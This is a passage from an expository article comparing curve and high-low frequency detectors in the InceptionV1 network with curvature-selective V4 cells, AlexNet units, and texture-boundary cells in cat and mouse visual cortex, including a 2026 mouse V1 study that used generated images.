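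These experiments did not include InceptionV1, so the comparison with its curve detectors has to rely on descriptions, and the descriptions differ in two ways. V4 cells can be much more selective for curvature. One cell preferred a sharp point on the left side of a shape, with a preferred curvature of 1.0 and a width σ of 0.39 on the study's scale. For a gentle bulge with a curvature of 0.2, the value fitted to some AlexNet units that prefer circles, the model's curvature term falls to

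exp(−(0.2 − 1.0)² / (2 · 0.39²)) ≈ 0.12

This cell should respond to the gentle bulge at only 12% of its maximum, whereas a curve detector in mixed3b responds over a wide range of radii.

The other difference is whether the response depends on which side of the curve belongs to the object. The top of a white ball and the underside of a white arch have the same outline, an arc like an upside-down U, but the ball bulges outward there and the arch is hollow. A V4 cell that prefers outward bulges at the top of a shape should respond to the ball but not to the arch. The curve detectors should respond to both because they are largely indifferent to fill and color. Later neurons could still determine which side is the object, for instance from the boundary detectors in the same layer as the curve detectors. The match with V4 is therefore partial. Both systems have single units that respond to curved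 contours at particular orientations, but the V4 cells appear to represent the shape of an object, while the mixed3b neurons represent a line.

The evidence that V4 cells share the curve detectors' weak preference for short perpendicular lines, called combing, is much weaker. The standard V4 test shapes are plain silhouettes without short lines along their edges, so responses to them cannot show whether the cells have this preference. Adding such lines would test for it directly. AlexNet has one element of the Circuits team's shortcut explanation for combing. In the units that Pospisil and colleagues examined in its second convolutional layer, the most suppressive patterns tended to run at right angles to the preferred ones at the same position, much like the perpendicular inhibition in InceptionV1's conv2d1.

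### Texture boundaries in cats, monkeys and mice

Nobody had described high-low frequency detectors in animals when *Zoom In* appeared, although some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that animals might have them. The team wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if biologists found a feature that researchers had first predicted from artificial networks.

Oleskiw and colleagues had earlier found V4 cells that respond best to intermediate blur, and Entezari and Bair took their blurred shapes from that study. They estimated that very roughly 20% of units are blur-selective in both V4 and AlexNet. But the V4 experiment blurred whole shapes, a method that missed most of the blur-boundary units in AlexNet, so it provides little evidence about whether V4 has such cells. Entezari and Bair predicted that the visual cortex does have them and suggested looking in V4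 with stimuli that contain a blur boundary.

They also point to cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to boundaries between textures even when brightness does not change. The orientation of the texture that drives such a cell may be unrelated to the orientation of the boundary it detects, as is also true of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. In macaques, however, a major study concluded that V2, an area between V1 and V4, is probably not directly involved in detecting shapes defined by texture.

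The closest biological match so far comes from mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded thousands of cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, while awake mice looked at 5,100 photographs. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's response to any image. For each cell they then generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at 85% or more of the strongest response. This resembles feature visualization with a diversity term, but the researchers also showed the images to the same mice the next day. Across 500 cells in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to each cell's single best image, fairly close to the prediction.

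In many cells, the receptive field had two separate parts. One part responded to a preferred texture even when the texture shifted, and the other required a particular pattern in a fixed position. The first part tended to prefer finer detail. In photographs that strongly excited these cells, the border between the two parts lined up with object boundaries, so Ding and colleagues suggest that the cells help separate objects from their surroundings. The Circuits team proposed much the same use for high-low frequency detectors.

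The mouse cells match the InceptionV1 detectors well in layout and likely purpose, but they are more selective. The InceptionV1 detectors respond to fine and coarse textures in general, whereas a mouse cell prefers a particular texture on the fine side and requires one fixed pattern on the other. The match would be closer if the mouse cells also formed a family whose boundaries covered every orientation.

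The resemblance is more convincing because Ding's team started from the animals' responses and did not decide in advance which tolerances to look for. However, the team generated the images using convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs, which may have biased the results toward images that such networks handle well. Recordings showed that the real cells did respond to these images, which reduces this worry, but other images that the networks did not produce might also be effective.

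The same procedure would work on a neuron such as 3a:136 in InceptionV1, without a second network to predict its responses. If the coarse side had the same pattern in all 20 images, the neuron would resemble the mouse cells much more closely than the present descriptions suggest. If both sides varied freely, the two systems would share a way of finding boundaries but not the same feature.
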